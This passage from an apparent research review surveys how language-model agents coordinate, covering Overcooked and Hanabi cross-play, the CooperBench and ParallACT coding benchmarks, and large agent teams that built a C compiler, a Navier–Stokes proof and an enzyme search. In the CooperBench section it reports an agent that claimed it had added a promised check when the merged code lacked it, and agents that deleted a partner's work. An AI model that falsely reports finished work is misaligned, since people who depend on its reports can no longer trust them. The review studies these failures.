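Most of Hayler and colleagues' tests used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their code agents had only one attempt to write a policy. Chirra and colleagues repeated that procedure with newer models. Even with one attempt, GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten games, so the newer models account for much of the difference.

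Testing and revision raised scores further. In all 30 pairings of three models with ten games, the revised programs scored higher than the first versions the agents had submitted for testing. In 25 of the 30, they also scored higher than programs written in a single response. In the wide demo kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol's program scored 76 when written in a single response and 162 after revision. Some of the improvement came from debugging, but Fable 5.1 also wrote simulated partners with different habits and tested its program with them.

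Writing the policy as code is not enough by itself, since Hayler and colleagues' code agents did worse than their text agents. But a tested program can check its partner's behaviour at every step and react by a fixed rule, which gives it an advantage over a model that chooses each move as it goes. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model cooks that correctly infer what their partner is doing but still continue with a plan that no longer fits. Conversation does not easily fix this. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), nearly all of 32 models solved mazes worse by talking with a copy of themselves than alone.

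GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both papers, and its results suggest that the game also affects performance. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it removed the wall at most 11% of the time, yet its programs scored 202 in the wide test-time kitchen. A cook in Overcooked can misread a signal, lose 20 points and learn from the mistake, whereas Bob gets only one guess. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its games at low reasoning effort and in 74% at high effort, so more reasoning can help, although it made some smaller models worse. Neither paper tested GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 on Cat and Dog. Doing so would be the simplest way to find out whether the newest models recognise that a stranger does not share their convention.

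More capable models don't automatically cooperate better with unfamiliar partners. When Chirra and colleagues told the agents to maximise their self-play scores instead, the stronger models scored higher in self-play and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. They were better at inventing private conventions, and also better at avoiding them when told to.

### Memorised benchmarks and shared training

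Unlike networks trained from scratch, language models may have read about these benchmarks. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked four models about Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or explain what made them difficult, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but none of the four models could draw a layout exactly.

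A model can use knowledge that it fails to recall when asked, so the two kitchens that the researchers designed are better evidence. Their layouts were new, though the rules were the same. Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 there in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play. In Hanabi, the models clearly did know the human conventions. They earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the conventions, but solved only 42% to 75% of worked examples.

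Memorised solutions therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the results, but shared habits are harder to rule out. Independent runs of one model share the same training, and models from different companies were trained on much of the same text. They may choose the same signal for that reason, just as Hayler and colleagues' programs settled on alphabetical order in the modified Tiny Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean. That is a fair defence of the agents' ability to work with one another, but it is less reassuring about their ability to work with a partner from a different background.

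### Partners from outside the method

Most of these cross-play scores pair separate runs of one method. A method that wrote the same program every time would get a perfect result on this test, because its cross-play score would equal its self-play score, but it might still fail with any other partner. Something close to this happened in Hanabi, where self-play with varied choices scored 24.4 in cross-play between its own runs but 4.4 with the bot Will-Hanabi. Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.5 in cross-play between runs and 14.9 with the same bot, even without the guide to its conventions.

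The coding agents passed some harder tests. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, programs from different models still scored above the best earlier cross-play results, and pairs of Astra and Fable 5.1 did best. But all these programs came from language models with similar instructions, and Chirra and colleagues tested none of them with live people. Bots trained on human games imitate average habits and, unlike people, do not get confused by an odd move or change their approach because a partner is annoying.

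Kang and colleagues tested their trained networks with people. Forty participants played one-minute games of Overcooked without knowing which method controlled their partner. The new method scored highest in all five kitchens, collided with people less often per dish, and received the best ratings for smooth cooperation. Scores were generally lower than with AI partners, which they attribute to differences in the participants' experience. Only the human partners were new to the networks, which had practised in the same simple kitchens.

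### What would count as a solution

A convincing test would use games that appeared after the agent's release and partners its developers had no part in making. The partners would include agents from several other organisations, trained by different methods, and people ranging from beginners to experts. Each pair would play together once. Some partners should change their approach halfway through, and some teams should have more than two players, as in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which put one agent in a kitchen with two people.

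The games should also require opposite kinds of judgement. In some, like Cat and Dog, an agent playing with a stranger should give up some reward to be certain. In others, like the test-time kitchens, the team does well only if one player risks sending a signal and the others learn what it means. An agent that always plays safe would fail half of the test, as would one that always trusts its own idea of what is natural.

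Pairs of human strangers would play the same games for comparison. Every agent would also play with a practised partner, to separate poor coordination from poor play. After each game, people would say whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it had got in their way. The survey of 73 Overcooked players in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) included both questions.

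The problem would be solved if an agent and a new partner of any kind scored as well on first meeting as experienced human strangers do, and broke down no more often. Breakdowns need to be measured separately because two teams can have the same average score but fail at different rates. In Tiny Hanabi, a pair that scores 10 in four games out of five and 0 in the fifth has the same average as a pair that always takes the safe 8, but most people would prefer the second pair in a task like sharing a narrow road, where a breakdown could cause a collision.

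## CooperBench: two coding agents changing the same program

CooperBench is a benchmark of 652 programming tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same program. Researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP released it in January 2026. The agents can message each other in plain English at any time, which ought to make coordination easier than in the hardest Overcooked kitchens, where the cooks have to invent their own signals.

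*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on programs from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each agent receives its own copy of the code and a description of a different feature to add, and may take up to 100 actions. It cannot see the other agent's copy or description. When both have finished, a script merges their changes and runs hidden tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

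The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines. For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so every task is solvable. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict, meaning that they change the same block of lines and git, the standard tool for combining versions of code, cannot combine the changes automatically. If an ordinary merge of the agents' work fails, the script tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small language model to clean up trivial differences.

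### Ten messages and a wrong default

One failed task involved Jinja, a Python library for producing web pages from templates. Its "groupby" function can group a list of users by city, for example. Agent 1 had to add a "case_sensitive" option, switched off by default so that "CA" and "ca" count as the same place. Agent 2 had to add a "reverse" option, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the few lines that list the function's inputs, so separate edits there would conflict.

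The agents expected their edits to conflict and exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and told Agent 2 to put "reverse" immediately after "case_sensitive". To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 included both options in its version, but it reported that "case_sensitive" was on by default. Agent 1 had correctly set it to off. Neither noticed the difference, and the pair failed. Confirming the default in one of their messages would have prevented this.

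### One agent compared with two

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to one agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 | 27 |

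The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 30% when agents work in pairs, but the counts imply a larger one. Across all five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, or 46% fewer. After adjusting for difficulty, Khatua and colleagues estimate a 41% drop. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Larger groups did worse still. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop is expected if each extra agent added a feature, because more features had to work. If each feature worked independently with the same probability q, then q² = 0.686 and q is about 0.83. Three features would all work q³ = 57% of the time, and four would all work q⁴ = 47% of the time. The measured rates were lower, so the additional agents also seem to have interfered with one another.

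### What talking achieved

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but pairs that could talk did no better than pairs that could not. Messages reduced merge conflicts, and with an ordinary merge, GPT-5's pairs passed 20% of tasks when they could talk and 14% when they could not. After the script tried its more lenient methods, both figures were 27.9%, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could repair anyway.

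The conflict rate was 29% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names.

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find out why coordination broke down. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. In the remaining 26%, communication failed, such as when one agent asked a direct question ("Which approach would you prefer?") and the other never answered.

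Each agent works on a separate copy of the program, so it cannot check what its partner reports. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this problem worse by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot verify, which is sensible with a user who may be lying but unhelpful with a teammate. They did not test this explanation.

### Separate requests from separate people

The agents in CooperBench are told that they have a partner. In a large company, though, two programmers may each send an agent to work on the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParallACT, a benchmark of this situation. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the paper, helped to pose the problem of ad hoc teamwork.

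ParallACT has 155 tasks of two kinds. In the 70 complementary tasks, each agent builds one of two parts that must work together. If one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, git merges them without a conflict but the program fails. In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, both requests require changes to the same code, but despite the name, a single program can satisfy both. The researchers kept only tasks in which their own two separate solutions fail when merged and a reconciled version passes.

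The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Cost is a weighted count of the tokens used, relative to the count for one agent given both requests.

| Condition | Contradictory, success (%) | Cost | Complementary, success (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62 | 1.00 | 86 | 1.00 |
| One agent, both requests and the tests | 98 | 0.74 | 100 | 0.54 |
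| Hand-off: first agent, then second | 54 | 1.18 | 77 | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50 | 1.88 | 80 | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 1.17 | 57 | 1.14 |
| Parallel, unaware, each with its own tests | 38 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Parallel, aware but unable to talk | 26 | 1.14 | 60 | 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20 | 1.42 | 63 | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages at set points, with inboxes | 32 | 2.23 | 77 | 1.39 |
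| Parallel, messages and the partner's request | 56 | 2.74 | 83 | 1.31 |

Three open models, each run in two harnesses, showed a similar pattern. On contradictory tasks, they averaged 60% with one agent, 19% with two agents in parallel and 60% with a hand-off.

### Why correct halves failed together

With the tests available, one agent solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, while two parallel agents solved 38%. Each parallel agent's half passed its own tests 98% of the time, so at least 96% of the merged programs would have passed if merging did no harm. But each parallel agent could run only its own tests, on its own copy, and both had stopped work before there was a merged program to test. The single agent ran both sets of tests on one program, so it found out when a change for one request broke the other and could try again.

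One task concerned a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is valid. The first request was to rewrite the function's rules so that it behaves the same in Python 2 and Python 3. The second was to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". When the agents worked in parallel without knowing of each other, one replaced the body of the function and left out the option, and the other added the option to the old body. Both versions passed their own tests, but merging them in git produced a conflict, and none of the automatic repairs worked. In the hand-off, the second agent started from the first one's code, added the option, and passed all the tests.

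The 38% figure measures how often two correct changes happen to fit together, in tasks selected because the researchers' own solutions conflict. It is a poor measure of coordination skill, because these agents did not know they had a partner.

### Which strategies helped, and what they cost

The parallel agents that could talk are a better test of coordination. Mediratta and colleagues found that these agents' messages were mostly to the point, unlike many in the January study. On contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code they shared in 88% of conversations and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. But they left about a third of the messages unread and read only about a fifth before they started editing, because they checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work.

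Agreement often didn't help either. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs passed. Two agents would settle on a design and then both write it into the same function, with different variable names or quotation marks. Git treats these as competing changes even if the code does the same thing.

Success rose to 56% when each agent also received its partner's request. Agents then usually agreed on one owner for the disputed code, and runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% of runs without one. In 15% of runs, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew. Some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions. These agents were told that someone would merge their changes and that the result had to satisfy both requests, whereas agents with the ordinary messaging instructions were told only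 that another agent had "a related requirement".

The hand-off gave the largest improvement for the tokens used. On contradictory tasks, it more than tripled the success rate of unaware parallel agents with almost the same number of tokens, though the second agent has to wait for the first. Giving both agents a second turn used many more tokens and had no clear benefit. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks, the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had added. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made this more common, apparently because they mistook the other agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task.

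Mediratta and colleagues object that hand-offs cannot scale, since each of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other ninety-nine. Programmers compromise by writing their changes in parallel, and whoever finishes later updates their version to include the earlier change and repairs any conflict. Neither study let an agent do this after the merge. Both relied on automatic methods, the most advanced of which was a very small language model. The scores therefore understate what two agents could achieve with this ordinary programming routine.

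### Results with a shared version history

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun of the benchmark that came closer to that routine. The two agents used GPT-5.5, shared a git repository and could fetch each other's changes. Pairs solved 51% of tasks, while single agents solved 56%. In January, the gap with GPT-5 had been 20 percentage points. Both the model and the tools had changed since then, so it is unclear which did more to narrow the gap.

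Sharing code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of tasks, the agents copied from each other until only one of the two features was left, and both submitted identical code.

Pairs solved 61% of tasks, more than single agents did, when one agent led and had to combine both features before submitting. Each pair also shared a task list and a notepad. In a smaller test, pairs solved 31 of 50 tasks with the full setup, 20 of 48 without the list and 15 of 46 without the notepad. But pairs were slower, with a median task time of 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with at most 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent. The leader typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished. The next section covers larger teams with a leader.

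The same trade-off may not apply to larger tasks. *WideSWE* (September 2026) is a benchmark of 120 tasks that each require changes in several repositories. The best of seven configurations solved 42.5%. Working on the repositories independently helped agents make some changes they had otherwise missed, but it did not improve overall success.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models did much better with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, so the gap could now be smaller than it was in these results.

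### Do human pairs do better?

The January paper contrasted agents with human teams, which it said usually gain from extra members, but it did not test any people. In the version that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October, pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents solved 3 out of 10 under the same constraints.

This supports the original claim quite well. Even if the developers attempted only ten tasks, nine successes would put their true success rate between roughly 60% and 98%. It also shows that splitting the work does not by itself make these tasks hard. A developer working alone could score at most 100%, so if the true rate for pairs is 90%, working in pairs lowered it by at most 10 percentage points. The October version also reports that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. The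 developers' advantage over GPT-5.5 with shared git is probably smaller than their advantage over the agents in this comparison.

### Training for teamwork and enforcing promises

None of the models in these studies were trained specifically for this kind of work. Myers reports in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the CooperBench researchers recommend training that rewards coordination as well as good code. CooperBench's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has listed a "cooperator" version of an open Qwen model since April, but without any scores. ParallACT could also be used for training, because a pair of agents can be rewarded automatically when their merged code passes its tests.

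Another approach is to make commitments enforceable. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system that has agents declare what they intend to change and checks whether the planned changes are compatible. Its designers planned to test it on 30 pairs of CooperBench features but had not done so as of July. The system could stop two agents from rewriting the same function, but it might not have caught the wrong default in Jinja, because the agents there had already agreed on where to edit.

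### What would count as a solution

A convincing test would use requests from different people, for programs that developers could not have trained their models on. Most of the requests should not affect one another. ParallACT's requests always do, so an agent that messages everyone about everything loses only tokens. In a real company, an agent would have to notice the few changes that matter to someone else.

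The agents should have what programmers have, including a shared version history, tests that run on the merged program, and a chance to repair a failed merge. Their partners should include people, who may take an hour to answer, and agents from other companies. Hidden tests would check that the new features work and that the rest of the program still does.

The same requests would go to human teams and to a single agent handling all of them. The problem would be solved if separate agents satisfied each request as often as the human teams and the single agent did, even as the group grew from two agents to twenty. The separate agents should also finish sooner than the single agent, since saving time is the main reason to work in parallel.

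## Large teams of agents: dividing a compiler, a proof and a database search

When CooperBench's researchers reran their benchmark in May 2026, pairs of agents did best with one of them in charge. Deciding who does what is among the oldest problems in multi-agent research. Its best-known solution is Reid Smith's 1980 contract net protocol, in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first agent chooses among the bids.

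Smith's main example was a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. An agent that needs help, for instance to find out what is moving in the north-east of the area, acts as manager. It announces the task to the other agents, stating who may bid (agents with sensors in the north-east), what a bid must contain (the position and type of each sensor) and when bidding closes. Agents that qualify and have time to spare send bids. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract to one or more agents. Each contractor reports its results when it finishes. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, acting as manager for them.

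The manager doesn't need to know beforehand who can do what, and if a contractor breaks down, the manager can announce the task again. But awarding one task at a time can waste time. Suppose agent X would need two hours for task A and three for task B, while agent Y would need three hours for A and ten for B. The manager announces A, and X wins it with the lower bid. For B, X then bids five hours, because it has to finish A first, and Y bids ten. X does both tasks in five hours while Y does nothing. If Y had taken A and X had taken B, they would have finished in three.

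The protocol also covers only part of the problem. In 1983, Randall Davis and Smith divided group work into four stages: breaking the problem into parts, handing them out, solving them, and combining the answers. The contract net handles only the second stage, so the manager must still divide the problem into nearly independent parts and combine the results. The two agents that worked on Jinja in CooperBench agreed on who would edit which lines, but their halves of the code treated a default differently.

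### A compiler built without a manager

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the programming language C into instructions for a processor. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which the company published in February 2026.

No agent assigned work to the others. The agents shared a git repository, and each claimed a task by adding a text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent picked another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, resolved any conflicts, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. The harness then started a new session with an empty memory. The agents could not message one another,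 but they left progress notes and lists of failed approaches in the repository for the next agent.

The agents claimed tasks first come, first served, without the bidding used in the contract net. Bidding would have helped little, since copies of one model would all have made much the same bid.

Carlini divided most of the work in advance by writing tests. While hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

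This broke down with the kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini's remedy used GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the agent could hand more of the suspect files back to GCC until the fault disappeared. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the suspects each time would find it in about ten tries. Different agents tested different files and so found different bugs, which let them work in parallel again. (Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.)

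Toward the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added an automatic check to stop changes that broke existing code, and gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it produces for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its output is also less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed.

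*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises an outside review by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design matters more when implementation is automated. Much of this project's design, from the overall goals to the GCC test, came from Carlini.

### A proof from about 10,000 agents

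The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it doesn't have to. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches, with its speed growing without bound in a finite time.

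People assigned the work at the top level. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI's researchers set an unreleased model to work on all the unsolved ones. They divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of each question. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others tried to disprove it. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

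Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance.

GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean would have rejected the proof if a mistake by any of the 10,000 agents had affected the final argument, so nobody had to decide which agents to trust.

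Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions seem fair. OpenAI does not explain how the agents in the successful group divided the work, which is the most important detail for understanding how they coordinated.

The message and token totals suggest that the agents mostly worked separately and occasionally shared a result. In solving the problem, they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have sent about three messages an hour. If each message went to a single agent, at most one in 18 of the 50 million possible pairs ever made contact. But a message could have gone to a whole group, in which case a few good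 ones might have mattered a great deal.

### A search of 1.9 billion protein clusters

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The scientists wrote one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 divided up the rest of the work. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

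The search took 949 agent sessions, which may not all have run at the same time. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and filed 19 reports for people to review. These results needed little merging, because whether a report on one enzyme is right doesn't depend on what another agent concludes about a different one.

An agent made the main find during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked for similar systems and earlier papers. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

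Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they do not know what the system does. A reviewing agent can reject a careless report, but unlike Lean, it cannot establish that a finding is correct.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' part as "only high-level direction". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the finding's originality because it matched unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic replies that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read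 them. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying but suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

### What the teams cost

| | C compiler | Navier–Stokes proof | DNA search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 at a time, nearly 2,000 sessions | About 10,000 at a time | 949 sessions |
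| Time | Two weeks | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | 21.5 hours |
| Tokens | 2 billion read, 140 million written | About 130 billion written | 215.6 million |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | "Millions of dollars" | – |
| Final check | Tests and comparison with GCC | Lean | Second agent, people, laboratory |

The proof's cost is an estimate that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The DNA search would have cost about $2,000 at the compiler's average price per token, but Mythos 5 may well be more expensive to run than Opus 4.6.

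The money spent on large teams mainly buys speed. A single agent writing at the average pace of the Navier–Stokes agents would have needed about a century to produce as much text as they did together. The question about fluids without viscosity took less than 1% of the agent-hours that Navier–Stokes could have used, so a hundred agents may be plenty for some famous problems.

### Why teams fail

The accounts above come from the builders of projects that worked. They don't show how often such teams fail, or what a single agent would have achieved with the same budget.

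In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues ran seven open-source team frameworks on more than 200 tasks, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had experts read the records. In a typical framework, agents play fixed roles such as manager, programmer and reviewer. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. About 42% of failures came from how the task or roles were specified, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking. In one team, the reviewer agent checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

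They then tried to repair ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. On a small set of programming tasks, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate from 25% to 34%. Sending work back for revision until a senior agent approved it raised the rate to 41%, but most tasks still failed. The models, mainly GPT-4o, were weak by current standards, so the proportions may be different now. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) note that the problems are old, but think they now arise from roles written in ordinary language and protocols that nobody states or verifies.

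### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, all given the same tools and the same total token budget. The builders' accounts lack such a comparison. The four kinds of team were: agents working independently, agents under a central organiser, agents discussing the task as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The study tested 180 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks.

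On financial analysis, a central organiser raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. An analyst can study revenue, costs and competitors separately and combine the results at the end. On PlanCraft, which involves planning a series of crafting steps in Minecraft, one agent succeeded 57% of the time, while every kind of team succeeded between 17% and 35% of the time. Each step uses up materials that later steps may need, so the agents cannot plan their parts separately. With a fixed token budget, every message between agents also leaves fewer tokens for thinking about the problem.

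The organiser helped partly by checking the other agents' work. By the researchers' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally organised ones 4.4 times. On a web-search benchmark, however, an organiser improved results by only 0.2%, while discussion among equals improved them by 9.2%.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. CooperBench's rerun with GPT-5.5 partly fits this finding. One agent could solve more than half of the tasks, and a pair of equals did slightly worse, but a pair with a leader did better than one agent. A low single-agent score does not guarantee that a partner will help, since the weaker models in CooperBench's January test also did worse in pairs.

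The Navier–Stokes team is consistent with this pattern, since a single agent presumably had almost no chance of solving the problem in a few days. But OpenAI did not have to limit the team to one agent's token budget, and a team that uses tokens inefficiently can still be the only way to get an answer by a deadline.

### The objection from older research

Some specialists doubt that such systems deserve the name "multi-agent". La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that these systems borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent research while ignoring its methods. Wooldridge, who made social ability one of the marks of an intelligent agent, is a co-author.

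La Malfa and colleagues mainly criticise language models for lacking native social behaviour. Developers train each model alone to answer a user, then assign it a role, such as reviewer, in a prompt. The model does not learn to infer other agents' goals, negotiate with them or enlist their help. It also tends to confuse its own information with another agent's, which could lead an organiser to lose track of which agent did what. In Camel, an early two-agent system, the agents sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that many supposed teams are ensembles, in which a program selects or combines answers from separate attempts.

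La Malfa and colleagues also object that the agents rarely operate asynchronously, with each starting and finishing in its own time. In a factory, one machine may deliver parts before the next has finished the previous batch, so designers must provide storage for the parts or a signal to wait. Most language-model teams avoid this problem by having agents take turns. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that dealt with asynchronous agents, in a field with more than 1,400 papers.

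Their last objection is that the agents communicate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and takes a lot of storage. Older systems used formal message languages that distinguish, for example, a request from a promise. Bădică and colleagues share the concern, but they also say ordinary language makes agents far more flexible and easier for people to guide.

### Solving coordination or avoiding it

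The compiler team's agents started and finished at different times, and git handled their conflicting changes, much as it does for human programmers. This answers the complaint about asynchrony. But when the team worked on the kernel, the 16 agents overwrote one another's work, as the older literature would predict.

The 2026 teams' work supports the critics' advice on communication more than it refutes it. The compiler's agents claimed tasks through files with fixed names and judged their work by running tests. The mathematicians' agents wrote to one another freely, but Lean, in which a statement has only one meaning, made their answer trustworthy. La Malfa and colleagues had recommended combining language models with formal methods in this way. Misunderstandings are still common when agents coordinate mainly through conversation, as in CooperBench.

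The complaint about social behaviour is harder to judge, because these teams needed so little of it. How much a team needs depends on how the parts of the work combine. Suppose that 10,000 agents each make an independent attempt at a problem, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which is more than 99.99%. Now suppose that the agents each build one part of a machine, that each part has a 99.9% chance of being right, and that all of them must work. The chance that the machine works is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000.

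The DNA search needed only one good report out of 19, even if the other 18 were useless. Similarly, only one of the groups trying to prove or disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture had to be right. Agents working on such tasks hardly have to coordinate if there is a reliable way to recognise success. The compiler's parts, however, had to fit together. Tests made this possible by catching bad parts early enough for an agent to repair them, but the agents still struggled most at the end, when nearly every change affected something else.

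Checkable subtasks therefore avoid much of the old difficulty. Well-run human organisations do the same, and a factory that needs constant discussion between workstations is badly laid out. The compiler team had no central organiser, which suggests that having one matters less than one might expect. With or without one, someone still has to find a good way to divide the work. When the work on the kernel proved hard to divide, 16 agents kept interfering with one another until Carlini thought of using GCC. That solution was available only because a finished C compiler already existed.

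Newer models may be better at cooperating. Chirra and colleagues found that the strongest coding agents of late 2026 can write programs that cooperate with independently developed partners, without special training in teamwork. Nobody has shown the same for thousands of agents whose work has to fit together.

### What would count as a solution

Suppose a team of agents had to design a small satellite that photographs farmland every week. A better camera produces more data, which requires a stronger transmitter and therefore a larger battery. The added weight may exceed the launch limit. The agents could not finish any part separately, and they would have no existing design to compare with. An outside group would keep a detailed simulator from the agents and run it only on the final design, so the agents would have to find conflicts between the parts themselves.

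People would state the mission and then leave the team alone. The agents would decide how to divide the work and whether to appoint a manager. Halfway through, the organisers would cut the weight limit by a tenth and remove some of the agents without warning, to see whether the rest noticed which decisions had to change.

The team would be compared with a single agent and with a crowd of agents, each given the same total number of tokens as the team. The single agent would have as much time as it needed. Each agent in the crowd would produce a complete design without communicating with the others, and the design that scored best in the simulator would be the crowd's result. If the crowd did as well as the team, the team's messages would have added nothing. OpenAI could run this comparison on a mathematical problem now by preventing half of its groups from exchanging messages.

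Coordination at this scale would be solved if teams of agents outperformed both a single agent and a group of agents that don't communicate, and matched experienced human engineers, on several unrelated projects of this kind. The advantage should also hold as a team grows from ten agents to a thousand, without a person dividing the work again.

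## The Minecraft building assistant: inferring a person's goal from their actions

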